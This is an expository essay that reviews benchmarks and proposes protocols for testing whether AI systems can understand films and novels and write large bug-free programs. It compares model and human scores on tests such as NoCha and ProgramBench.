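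A perfect judge could agree with the average of many raters much more closely than one person usually does. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 raters' scores for language learners' fluency was so reliable that a perfect judge could reach 0.99 against it, but a single trained rater reached only 0.62. A machine that reached 0.70 would be better than one trained rater and still far from perfect. When people agree very little with each other, even a low score is enough to match them. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a model judge's ratings of stories had a correlation of 0.44 with the median of three people's ratings, while one person's ratings had an average correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two.

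Models can outscore people when the answer is a matter of fact. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) removed quotations from literary criticism and asked for the missing passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 62.5 percent of them, and human experts found 50 percent.

A pass mark of 90 percent may be too strict for some tests and too lenient for others. People scored 82 percent on one set of film questions, and software maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of the human-written patches in another test. A safer standard is to have the same panel mark people and the machine together, and to require the machine's score to be no more than, say, five points below the people's score. Both scores have error bars, so the two sides also have to agree on whether the machine must be probably or almost certainly within five points to pass.

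## Testing whether a system understands a film

Understanding a film takes several abilities, and a system may have some without the others. Suppose a new thriller is about a gang of bank robbers whose driver secretly works for the police. An examiner could check whether the system can do six things:

- follow the plot, meaning what happens, in what order and because of what;
- track who knows what, such as which robbers have found out about the driver by the dinner before the robbery;
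- infer motives, such as why the driver warns one robber, Ana, to stay at home;
- notice the twist, and explain how earlier scenes look different once the driver's secret is out;
- know when to laugh, including at jokes that no character reacts to;
- summarise the film without inventing anything or giving the secret away.

Five of these come from Marcus's 2022 list or from the wording that he and Brundage later agreed on. Neither includes tracking who knows what, but the other abilities depend on it. Explaining why Ana trusts the driver, for example, requires realising that she doesn't know what the audience knows.

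### The Classical Hollywood Narrative Benchmark

In August 2026 Bamman and colleagues published a test based on films that many people had seen and that copyright owners were unlikely to have withdrawn. They took the 100 highest-earning films of each year from box-office reports in *Variety* magazine and searched US copyright records for those probably in the public domain. That left 61 sound films, all from 1963 or earlier, including *His Girl Friday* and *A Star Is Born*.

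Team members watched the films and wrote 779 four-option questions. The filter described earlier removed many questions that leading models could answer without the film, leaving 628 in eight categories.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 155 | Why didn't Charles leave right after murdering Meinike? |
| Character | 135 | Which character smokes? |
| Setting | 100 | Which of these places do we never see from the inside? |
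| Object identification | 92 | What do the neighbours keep using to cope with the heat? |
| Temporality | 53 | In what order do the police arrest four characters? |
| Perspective | 49 | Who sees Dr. Besant come in first, a character or the audience? |
| Representation | 22 | Do two named women talk to each other about something other than a man? |
| Symbolism | 22 | What does washing dishes stand for in Marilyn's song? |

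The question about Charles is about a motive, but spotting a cigarette only takes attention. Questions about motives have no separate category, so the overall score is a weak guide to whether a system can explain why characters act as they do.

The researchers then varied how much of each film the models received. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of the models answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

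| What the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No film | 26.6 | 25.2 | 22.1 |
| 256 still frames, no sound | 39.3 | 34.2 | – |
| Subtitles only | 48.1 | 39.2 | 36.9 |
| Written descriptions of short clips with sound | 58.9 | 48.1 | 45.9 |
| Full video with sound | 61.1 | – | – |

Dialogue alone helped more than pictures alone. But 256 frames is only one every 21 seconds in a 90-minute film, so a slap or a glance can easily fall between two frames. Going from 64 frames to 256 raised scores by less than five points, while replacing the frames with the full video and its sound raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by almost 22 more. Gemini 3 Flash produced the written descriptions for all three models, and it did about as well with them as with the video.

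Researchers on the project scored 82.0 percent on 133 questions about ten of the films. They hadn't written those questions, and they could go back to any scene. Some of their errors came from questions with more than one defensible answer, and others from details that are easy to miss. After the same correction for guessing as before, the scores were about 76 percent for the researchers and about 48 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

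That comparison is rough. With 133 questions, the human score could be off by six or seven points either way. The people also seem to have answered some questions that the filter removed, because their 13.3 questions per film is close to the average before filtering (12.8) and well above the average after it (10.3).

A bigger problem is that all the scored systems were small models. The researchers used larger ones, such as GPT-5.5, for the filter, but didn't report their scores on the films. The 21-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and people therefore doesn't show how the best systems of late 2026 compare with people. Larger models would probably do better. In *MTAVG-Bench 2.0* (2026), where models look for faults in the acting, mood and camera work of AI-generated clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.2 and Gemini 3 Flash 54.0. But finding faults in clips is a different task, so that difference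 doesn't predict how well the larger model would follow a film.

### Movie Facts and Fibs

True-or-false claims avoid some of the problems of multiple choice. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) presents 868 pairs of claims about 53 films made between about 1920 and 1970. Each pair has a fact and a "fib" that differs from it as little as possible. For the thriller, the fact might be that the driver warns Ana before the robbery, and the fib might be that he warns her afterwards.

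The system judges each claim separately and gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. A system that rejects every claim scores zero, even though it judges half of the claims correctly.

People who had watched the film and answered from memory got 90.5 percent of the single claims and 84.1 percent of the pairs right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, got 63.8 percent of the pairs right from still frames and subtitles. The people could also hear the soundtrack, and only one person was tested on each film. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so this gap is out of date.

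The researchers chose films with few user reviews on the film site IMDb, but the model could still judge some claims from the title and year alone. Bamman and colleagues quote an earlier result in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 66.3 percent of single claims correctly this way, where guessing gives 50. In the current version, Zaranis and colleagues report that it judged 45.4 percent of pairs correctly. Strangely, it did worse when given a Wikipedia synopsis, at 27.9 percent, perhaps because it rejected true claims that the synopsis didn't mention.

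For some claims about single scenes, the researchers also gave the model frames from the relevant scene instead of the whole film. Its score rose from 59.4 to 74.0 percent, so some of its errors came from failing to find the right scene. Those errors still count as failures to follow the film, because following a two-hour film includes picking out what matters in it.

### Beliefs, motives and feelings

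The newest test is mainly about who knows what. Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write the 6,327 questions in *LF-VideoQA*, which cover 94 films released in 2023 or later. In one of the films, *Sinners*, Sammie glimpses Stack and Mary in a back room and tells the others that Stack is busy. They believe him, and each learns the truth at a different moment, depending on what they see. One question is what each of them believes at a particular point.

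Systems answer in their own words. Each question has a list of points that a complete answer must include, and a model judge marks each point as included, omitted or contradicted. The best system included 51 percent of the required points when it had the screenplay, while the best result from silent video with subtitles was 28 percent.

These results don't describe the best systems either, because the researchers tested only models that anyone can download. The main results also have no human score for comparison. Two people who checked 150 of the questions agreed on keeping only 83 percent, so even a perfect viewer might not get full marks.

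Motives are harder to mark because several can be plausible at once. In an example from *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a woman named Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for a phone. In the answer key, her motive is curiosity. Two pictures later the phone shows family photographs, and the correct answer is now that she misses the people she loves.

Asking the same question twice is a good way to test whether a system changes its answer when it gets new evidence. But the first picture doesn't rule out one of the "wrong" options, that Debbie is checking for urgent messages. Trained annotators agreed fairly well when choosing from fixed lists of motives, with kappas between 0.75 and 0.81. No model chose exactly the right set of motives more than 40 percent of the time.

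*LongEmo* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongEmoBench, which has 1,975 questions about feelings in about 70 hours of sitcoms, video diaries, reality shows and other videos. On scenes of about a minute, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.6 percent on why people felt as they did, but only 57.9 percent on how their feelings changed. The difference may come partly from the marking, because a model judge gave partial credit for explanations of causes, while answers about changes had to match labels from a list of 26 emotions. The scores alone therefore don't show that the model understands causes better than changes. On whole episodes of about 20 minutes, the best system, which the researchers built, scored 60.2 percent.

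*TAKE 85* (Shinozaki-Conefrey, Pascaud and colleagues, 2026) tests models on why the directors of 398 short films chose particular lighting, music or editing. The best model scored 58 out of 100. A system doesn't need to explain these choices to understand a film, since a viewer can understand why a character lies without knowing why the director made the room blue.

Humour has had less attention in tests of whole films. Mago, Mettes and Rudinac (2025), in *Looking Beyond the Obvious*, list nine collections of humour, sarcasm and satire, but most of them only require the system to attach a label, such as funny or not funny. (They searched for papers published up to September 2024.)

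| Ability | Closest existing test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Following the plot | Bamman and colleagues; Zaranis and colleagues | Explanations in the system's own words |
| Tracking who knows what | Shaar and colleagues | A human score and results for the best models |
| Inferring motives | Chung and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Open questions about whole feature films |
| Noticing a twist | Shaar and colleagues, on when characters learn the truth | Whether the system's own expectations change |
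| Knowing when to laugh | The collections that Mago and colleagues list | Timing over a whole film |
| Summarising | The synopses from subtitles in Nayeem and colleagues' test | Pictures, and a check for spoilers |

### Does reading a transcript count as watching?

Marcus wrote about a system that can "watch" a film, but in a film with a lot of dialogue, most of the story is in the dialogue. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro frames as well as subtitles raised its score on Movie Facts and Fibs only from 58.9 to 63.8 percent, and most other models gained little or nothing. In the Hollywood test, models tended to do best on films they could already follow from subtitles.

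Pictures mattered more for questions about who knows what. Shaar and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.6, different versions of the same films and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for completeness and accuracy. The model scored 0.10 with silent video, 0.17 with subtitles and 0.30 with both. It scored 0.51 with the screenplay, but that comparison favours the screenplay because the questions and answers came from it.

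The issue is clearer in a nearly wordless film such as *All Is Lost* (2013), in which Robert Redford plays a man alone on a sinking yacht. Near the end he lights a fire on his life raft, although the raft is all he has left. Viewers know why because they have seen the light of a passing boat. A system that receives only the subtitles has almost no information from which to work this out, even if it understands text well.

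Blind people can understand *All Is Lost* with the help of audio description, in which a narrator says what is on the screen, so understanding a film doesn't depend on seeing it. But the narrator has already watched the film and decided that the light matters. A system that answers questions from such a description has shown that it can understand a story told in words, which is closer to the claim about novels.

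It seems fair, then, to require that the system receive the film's picture and sound, and to let it turn them into text itself. It may also receive the subtitles, since human viewers can use them. It should not receive the screenplay, because the stage directions may state what the actor only hints at. If a second AI model writes the descriptions, the test covers both models, and both must pass the checks that the film is new to them. Bamman and colleagues found signs that Gemini's knowledge of the old films had affected its descriptions, and therefore the answers of another model that read them.

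### A protocol for one new film

Two opponents could use the following procedure. The numbers are suggestions, but both sides have to accept them before anyone sees the film.

1. They list all films due for wide release in the next two months and draw one by lot. They freeze the system before the first public screening and run the checks for newness described earlier. They will probably have to wait for a digital copy, but reviews that appear in the meantime can't help a frozen system without web access.

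2. They recruit 28 people who know nothing about the film. Three write the questions, ten watch the film and answer them, five answer after reading only the subtitles, five answer without either, and five watch the film and act as graders.

3. The writers produce 40 questions that take a few sentences to answer: 20 about motives, eight about who knows what, eight about the plot and four about the twist. A motive question should name the action and leave the reason open. "Why does the driver warn Ana?" is better than "Does the driver warn Ana because he feels guilty?" For each question, the writers list the points they expect and the errors that would make an answer wrong. Graders may still accept a different reading if the film supports it.

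4. At least 12 of the 40 questions must depend on something that nobody says aloud. A question belongs to this group only if no more than one of the five subtitle readers answers it acceptably. The writers also prepare spare questions, and use them to replace any that two or more of the people without the film can answer.

5. Each motive question has two follow-up questions, also written in advance. One asks which scenes support the answer. The other changes a fact, for example by asking whether the driver would still have warned Ana if she had already seen his badge. In five cases the examiner also mentions a scene that isn't in the film, to see whether the system plays along. The examiner gives no hints, and the ten viewers get the same follow-up questions.

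6. For the twist, the examiner stops the film shortly before the secret comes out and asks what is going on and which characters are telling the truth. After the film, the examiner asks again. Nobody has to predict the twist, but a good second answer explains what changed and which earlier scenes now mean something else.

7. The system takes the test in three separate sessions with no shared memory. It gets only the title in the first, only the subtitles in the second, and the whole film with sound in the third. Only the third counts towards the pass mark. If the system can answer many of the 12 visual questions from the subtitles when the human readers couldn't, the opponents should suspect that it already knew the story.

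8. The graders mark all the answers blind. An answer counts, together with its follow-ups, if at least three of the five graders find no plain error and think the evidence is good enough.

9. The ten viewers press a button whenever something amuses them. The system lists the ten moments it considers funniest and explains each joke. A moment counts if at least three viewers pressed the button there and the graders accept the explanation. If the viewers hardly laugh at all, the opponents skip this part or draw a comedy for it.

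10. The system writes a 200-word summary for someone who hasn't seen the film. The graders look for inventions. The five people who haven't seen the film guess the ending before and after reading the summary, and if at least two more of them get it right afterwards, the summary has spoiled the film.

To pass, the system must score no more than two questions below the viewers' average on the 40 questions, and no more than one below their average on the 12 visual ones. If the viewers average 34 on the full set, the system needs 32. It must also get seven of its ten funny moments right and write a summary without inventions or spoilers. A side that cares only about motives could drop these last two requirements, but it would then be testing Marcus's 2022 claim, not the later one.

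A system exactly as good as viewers who average 34 would still score below 32 by chance about one time in seven, even if its answers were independent of each other. The opponents would also have to repeat the test with other films from the list before either could say much about mainstream films in general.

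## Testing whether a system understands a novel

A test on a novel avoids the arguments about pictures and sound, because a system can receive exactly the same text as a human reader. But Marcus's claim requires answers that go "beyond the literal text", and people can disagree about how far beyond. Here is an invented passage from late in a novel:

> Marta laid two places, as she had every evening since the funeral. "Who's coming?" asked the boy from next door. "My husband's late," she said. After dinner she washed both plates, though only one was dirty.

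An examiner could ask three questions about it:

- *How many plates did Marta wash?* This asks for a stated fact. She washed two.
- *Whose funeral was it?* This takes an inference. No sentence says that it was her husband's, but hardly any reader would miss it.
- *Is Marta lying to the boy?* This calls for interpretation. "Late" can also mean dead, so she may be telling him the truth in a way he won't understand. Or she may half believe that her husband will walk in. Both readings fit.

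In a real novel the funeral might come 200 pages before the dinner, so even the inference could depend on connecting two distant scenes.

### True and false claims about new novels

To build the reading test NoCha, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (*One Thousand and One Pairs*, 2024) recruited people who said they had read a novel from 2023 or 2024. These readers wrote pairs of claims about the novel, one true and one false, that differ as little as possible. The test covers stated facts and inferences but mostly leaves out interpretation, because the researchers checked for claims that seemed subjective.

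One pair of claims on NoCha's website is about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. The true claim is that a character called Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The reader who wrote the pair explained that the "key" is really a cure for a poison, so it doesn't open a portal.

The model receives the whole novel and one claim, explains its reasoning in a paragraph and answers true or false. The claims come in pairs and, as in Movie Facts and Fibs, the model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing scores 25 percent. The 1,001 pairs cover 67 books, four of them classics. Producing the pairs cost only $3,330, mainly because the writers had already read the books. Running the commercial models cost about $8,000.

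GPT-4o did best in 2024, getting 55.8 percent of pairs right. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4 percent, and none of the models with downloadable weights beat guessing. Human readers got 97.4 percent of single claims right (148 out of 152), compared with about 77 percent for GPT-4o. If the 152 claims made up 76 pairs, the readers got at least 72 pairs right, or 95 percent, so they were well ahead on both measures.

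*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4 percent by February 2025. Both OpenAI models are long out of date, so neither score shows what the best systems of late 2026 can do. The test is also dated, since a current system may have trained on novels from 2023 and 2024, or on reviews of them.

The pairs about classic novels, which anyone can download, are already useless for this purpose. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o judged 80.2 percent of those claims correctly without seeing the books, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model scored lower when given excerpts.

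Some of the errors from 2024 were failures to infer what the text implied. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, the ghost of the heroine's grandmother plays music to cheer her up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the claim that the ghost was benevolent because the novel never says so outright. The instructions may partly explain this, since the model was told to answer "false" if any part of a claim was false. Overall, the model correctly judged 84 percent of the false claims but only 55 percent of the true ones.

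The choice of novels also affects the score. The six commercial models averaged 56 percent on historical fiction and 39 percent on fantasy, science fiction and other books with unrealistic elements, perhaps because general knowledge helps less in an invented world. A test with few such books could make a system look better than it is.

Examiners could have a model write the claims for about 5 cents each instead of $1.70, but those claims would test something different. Pham and colleagues had models write 19,000 claims from summaries and chapter outlines, and trained small models on most of them. One model's score on new machine-written claims rose from 28 to 76 percent, while its score on NoCha rose only from 17 to 32. The human readers who wrote NoCha's claims had used details that outlines often leave out.

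### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A true-or-false answer doesn't show how the system reached it. Three members of Karpinska's team checked the models' explanations for seven books they had read themselves. The explanation was wrong for 22 percent of GPT-4o's correct answers and 66 percent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case, GPT-4o correctly denied that a woman had called a man named Levi to help her get rid of a body, but part of its evidence was a sentence about strangling that isn't in the novel.

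In a harder test, Yu and colleagues had AI models invent backstories for characters in 13 novels and asked whether each backstory was consistent with the book. In one backstory, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, secretly studies an Indian medical text in Goa and becomes an expert on poisons. The annotators labelled this a contradiction because Faria never shows this expertise in the novel. For 88 percent of the backstories, the evidence for the label came from more than one part of the book.

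Three people who knew the novels judged 82 percent of a sample of 100 backstories correctly, and gave both the right answer and a sound reason for 79 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from memory, averaged 69 percent correct. In its best run, it gave both the right answer and a sound reason in 43 percent of cases.

This is weak evidence about reading, because the models never received a whole novel. They worked from memory, from web searches or from excerpts that amounted to about a twentieth of an average book. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the gap between the models' answers and their reasons is large enough that examiners should mark both.

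### Keeping track of a whole book

Readers noted how much of the book someone would need to judge each of 121 NoCha pairs. Nearly half of these pairs depended on the whole book. The commercial models got 42 percent of those right, compared with 60 percent of the pairs for which one or two sentences were enough.

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of length more directly. It gave 40 old novels of very different lengths to seven models released in early 2025 and asked them to summarise the plot, say where each character was last seen and estimate how much time the story covers. Paying people to write an answer key would have been expensive, so the study compared each model's answers about the whole novel with answers the same model had built up chapter by chapter.

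The two sets of answers began to diverge in novels of more than about 50,000 words. GPT-4.1's summaries scored about 0.8 out of 1 at every length, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 0.75 for the shortest novels to 0.30 for the longest. No model scored above 0.27 on where the characters were.

These scores measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that misreads every chapter in the same way will still score well. The question about time is also a poor test of reading, because the models did about as well when given only the title and author.

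Fiction.liveBench separates length from difficulty in another way. According to Epoch AI, the test has 36 questions about 30 stories, with each story cut to several lengths that keep the key details. If a system answers a question correctly with the short version but wrongly with the long one, the extra text probably caused the error.

In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 old novels with summaries by nine models, including newer ones such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used another model to match each sentence to the chapters it described. The human summaries covered the books fairly evenly, while most of the models gave extra weight to the ending, especially when they had the full text.

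The difference is small, though the researchers treat it as a sign that models engage less well with long texts. The average sentence in a human summary described a point 54 percent of the way through the book, compared with 57 percent for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT 5.4 also skipped 17 percent of chapters, while people skipped 22 percent. Someone who dwells on the ending hasn't necessarily misunderstood the book, and the comparison doesn't measure whether the summaries are correct. Still, the models' greater focus on later parts is a good reason to ask questions about every part of a novel.

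### The author as grader

An author knows better than anyone what happens in their story, so *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used writers as judges of AI summaries of their own work. Nine skilled writers supplied 25 short stories that had never appeared online, so the models could not have seen them in training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarised the stories, and the writers scored each summary from 1 to 4 for coverage, accuracy, readability and analysis.

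Each of the three models made factual mistakes in more than half of its summaries, though GPT-4 and Claude wrote excellent summaries about half the time. Most of the writers also highlighted errors and sorted them by type, such as misstating what a character felt or why something happened. Graders could use the same error types for answers about novels.

Authors are less suited to judging interpretation. To get full marks for analysis, a summary had to touch on something the story's writer had hoped to communicate. Many critics would object that a story can mean things its author never intended, and a summary that found such a meaning might get no credit for it. The writers also saw no summaries by people, so there is no human score for comparison.

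*Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, 2026), an article on Columbia University's website, quotes Subbiah as saying that even the best model is "essentially a coin flip" for reliable analysis. The method is still useful, but although the sentence is in the present tense, the models date from 2023, so the result is almost no evidence about current systems.

### Can a question with one right answer test interpretation?

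Some scholars think these tests rely far too much on questions with one right answer. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) divided story understanding into 50 tasks and compared them with 78 existing benchmarks, half of which had no data available. They estimate that the benchmarks cover only 27 percent of the tasks well. Hardly any of the benchmarks test suspense and surprise, style, events, or point of view.

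They also sort the tasks by how far readers can reasonably differ. A question about a character's name has one right answer. Most readers would give the same answer about the relationship between two characters. Questions about motives, conflicts and morals have a range of possible answers, depending on context. Marcus's claim covers conflicts and motivations, so by this scheme a test with only single-answer questions would miss much of it.

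NoCha, by contrast, is evidence that careful readers agree on a lot that a novel never says outright. New readers agreed with 148 of the 152 labels they checked, although many of the claims, such as the one about the kindly ghost, go beyond what the novel states. However, some of that agreement comes from removing subjective claims. Yu and colleagues kept more of the doubtful cases, and their annotators found it hard to agree whether a monk in a martial-arts novel could plausibly be about 120 years old, given that several healthy fighters in the book are over 100.

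Single-answer questions can test interpretation by ruling out bad readings. Nobody can prove whether Marta is lying, but someone who thinks she has invited a guest has misread the passage, and a true-or-false question can reveal that mistake. Such questions can't distinguish a dull but defensible reading from a brilliant one. A system might also reject every bad explanation of Marta's behaviour without being able to offer a good one. The version of the claim that Marcus and Brundage agreed on covers only what would be clear to ordinary people. True-or-false questions can probably test most of that, but testing whether a system can explain motives still requires open questions.

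### One market, several standards

This disagreement recurs in the comments on *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, a question on Manifold that uses Marcus's 2022 wording. The market's creator will judge the outcome and has promised to give the model the whole text of a novel published after its training and ask it questions. The answers will be short, not essays. In 2025 traders put the chance of success at 96 percent.

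One commenter first assumed that the AI only had to match an average middle-school pupil, which a chatbot could do by learning from study guides such as CliffsNotes. The commenter doubted that any AI would pass the exams of a demanding undergraduate literature programme by 2029, and asked whether it would have to write at the level of an undergraduate thesis. Another question in the thread was who the protagonist of Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is. The novel consists of one character's poem and another's commentary on it, so a short answer can hardly settle the question.

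A sceptic instead tested ChatGPT on a joke in which patients behind a fence chant "10", poke a curious passer-by in the eye and start chanting "11". ChatGPT didn't identify the number as a count of victims. In 2025 someone posted a correct explanation from a newer model, DeepSeek R1. Another trader said that GPT-4 could already discuss an entire short story, but the sceptic replied that the questions had been "surface level".

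The 96 percent is therefore hard to interpret. It forecasts how one person will judge a test, and the terms don't specify the number of novels, the number of questions or the pass mark. The market could resolve yes if a model answered nine out of ten questions about a single book, and most of the commenters' doubts would remain.

### A protocol for both sides

The creator and the commenters could agree on one test with three parts, as long as they report the essays separately.

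| Part | Task | When the system gets credit | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Ten true-or-false pairs per novel, with a reason for each answer | Both answers are right and both reasons are sound | The market |
| Short answers | Ten open questions per novel | Two of three graders find no plain error and enough evidence | The market |
| Essays | 1,500 words defending one reading against a rival reading, for five of the novels | Scholars prefer its essay to a student's | Whether it can do university-level work |

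The testers freeze the system, then randomly pick 20 novels published afterwards, from all genres. Each novel has to pass the checks for newness described earlier. The testers then hire ten people per novel. Two write the questions and three grade the answers, and these five may have already read the book. The other five read it for the first time and answer the same questions as the system, with the book open.

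The writers work without AI and take questions from each quarter of the novel. At least six of the ten pairs must depend on something the text never states, or on events in different chapters. Four of the open questions are about motives, two are about conflicts, and two are about what the narrator hides or gets wrong. For the last two, the system and the readers stop two thirds of the way through the novel and say what they suspect and why. The questions about the narrator and the reader's suspicions would cover some of what Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper found missing.

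Each pair and each open question is worth one point, so a novel is worth 20. The system passes a novel if it scores no more than two points below the five readers' average, and it passes the test if it passes at least 18 of the 20 novels. Suppose that the readers average 17 points on every novel. A system that is exactly as good would pass the test about 85 percent of the time. If it answered 80 percent of the questions correctly instead of 85, its chance would fall to 22 percent, and at 75 percent it would be below 1 percent. (These figures assume that its answers are independent of each other.)

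A system that passes on exactly 18 of 20 novels could still fail on as many as 28 percent of all such novels, at 95 percent confidence. If the two sides want "reliably" to mean a lower failure rate than that, they need to test more books.

The readers would cost about $37,500 at $25 an hour, which is within the range NoCha's writers earned. That budget allows seven hours to read an average novel, three to answer the questions, and five for each writer and grader. The cost is far less than the $25 million or more that Marcus once suggested for a full comprehension challenge.

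For the essays, five final-year literature students each write about the same five novels. Scholars compare the system's essay on each novel with each student's, without knowing who wrote which, for a total of 25 comparisons. They could adapt the guideline that literary professionals followed in *LitSeg* (2026), a study of how to divide literary texts into passages for AI systems to search. An essay that misrepresents the text loses to one that doesn't. If both are accurate, the scholars choose the one with the deeper and better-supported reading. The system gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and passes with at least 12.5 points.

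If the system passes the claims and short answers but loses on the essays, the market resolves in favour of the optimists. The commenter who asked about a thesis can open a new market.

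## Testing whether a system can write large programs without bugs

The claim about code looks easier to test than the claims about films and novels, because anyone can run a program and see what it does. Marcus predicted that AI would not reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or a conversation with a non-expert. Length alone is no longer an obstacle, and the difficult part of the claim is "bug-free". In February 2026, Carlini reported that a team of AI agents had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

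### What counts as a bug

A program's specification describes what the program should do, and a bug is a difference between that description and what the program does. Suppose the manager of a village hall asks for a booking program and specifies that members can cancel up to 24 hours before a booking starts. If the program refuses a cancellation three days ahead, it has a bug.

But the clocks go forward one weekend in spring. A member who cancels a 10 a.m. Sunday booking at 10 a.m. on Saturday that weekend gives a full day's notice by the calendar but only 23 hours by the clock. One program accepts the cancellation and another refuses it. The manager probably never thought about this case, so no test can show which program has the bug.

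A program can also do exactly what the manager asked for and still be wrong for the hall, for instance by allowing back-to-back bookings with no time for cleaning. People would ordinarily call that a bug too, but the mistake is in the specification.

Real descriptions of programs leave a lot open. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, considered using the documentation of open-source programs as specifications, but the documentation left out too much. Instead, they had an AI model write specifications from the programs' tests, and revised the specifications until their gaps and contradictions caused fewer than 5 percent of the failures in trial runs. The final specifications have a median length of about 5,600 words, far more than most customers would write.

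Marcus's claim allows for conversation, which helps because a good programmer would ask the manager about cleaning. But nobody will ask about everything, so the two sides need a rule for whatever isn't discussed. The simplest rule is that behaviour counts as a bug only if it conflicts with something the customer wrote or answered, or with something any competent programmer would take for granted, such as not losing bookings.

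### Why testing can't show that a program has no bugs

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. The booking program is even harder to test exhaustively, because its response to a request also depends on every earlier booking.

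A low failure rate is easier to show than the absence of bugs, but showing a very low rate can take impractically long. In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that flies aircraft, which is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula given earlier, showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it still takes 340 years.

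Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most versions agreed on. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the versions rarely fail together would require testing the combined system for as long as a single program with the same target failure rate. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't establish failure rates this low.

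A village hall's booking system can be acceptable with one failure in 1,000 bookings, and tests can show that the failure rate is that low. But a program with a low failure rate can still have bugs. For example, a fault in how it handles clock changes may have no effect for months and then affect every cancellation on one weekend.

### What a proof adds

A mathematical proof can cover every input. Someone writes a requirement as a formal statement, for example that two confirmed bookings for the same room never overlap, and a proof-checking program confirms that the code can't violate it.

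Proving that a program is correct works in practice. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that most of its stages are correct. Researchers at the University of Utah fed huge numbers of random programs to C compilers and found hundreds of bugs, many of them in the two most popular open-source compilers. The few they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

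A proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware, the operating system and any unproved libraries. No one can prove that the formal statement captures what the manager meant. If it doesn't mention cleaning time, a program that leaves no time to clean the hall can still be proved correct. Some requirements are also hard to state formally, such as that a pensioner should be able to understand an error message. A proof can therefore justify the claim that a program is free of certain kinds of bugs, which is a stronger guarantee than any test can give, but not the claim that it is bug-free in the everyday sense.

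### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) avoids vague descriptions by using existing programs as specifications. The AI system gets a working program, which it can run but not read, and the user documentation. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can check what should happen in an odd case by trying that case on the original.

The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. The originals have a median of 8,635 lines of code, a little below Marcus's threshold. Each system had up to six hours per program and no internet access, and could use any programming language.

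An AI agent produced the tests by fuzzing, which means running a program with many different inputs. It recorded how the original program responded and read the source code to find parts its tests had not yet reached. The researchers discarded tests that a dummy program could pass. That left nearly 249,000 tests, a median of 770 per program, which they never showed to the systems being tested. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran 80 percent of the lines of code on average, compared with 57 percent for the developers' own tests. They ran only 47 percent of FFmpeg's lines, so a faulty copy of it could pass.

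None of the nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests for six of the 200 programs. The models might have done better if they had kept working longer. They nearly always submitted their work before time ran out, and Claude Opus 4.7's attempts cost only $3.81 each on average, while Carlini spent about $20,000 on the compiler.

The score of zero lasted less than a week. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reported that GPT-5.5 had solved one program at two settings, writing in C at one and in Python at the other. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a score of 7 percent for that model, or 14 of the 200 programs. A November copy of the company's results table lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 19 percent, or 38 programs.

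AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench* (2026), a page on a site that compares AI models, lists a much higher score of 87.6 percent for Fable 5.1. The page doesn't define this score, but it is probably the average share of tests passed.

| Measure | Best of nine models, May 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, September | Claude Fable 5.2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass every test | 0% | 7% | 19% |
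| Programs that pass at least 95% of tests | 3% | – | – |
| Average share of tests passed | – | 87.6% (probably) | – |

The 7 percent and 87.6 percent figures are compatible because passing every test is very hard. If a new program had a 99.9 percent chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the results were independent, it would have only a 46 percent chance of passing them all. With a 99 percent chance per test, its chance of passing them all would be close to zero.

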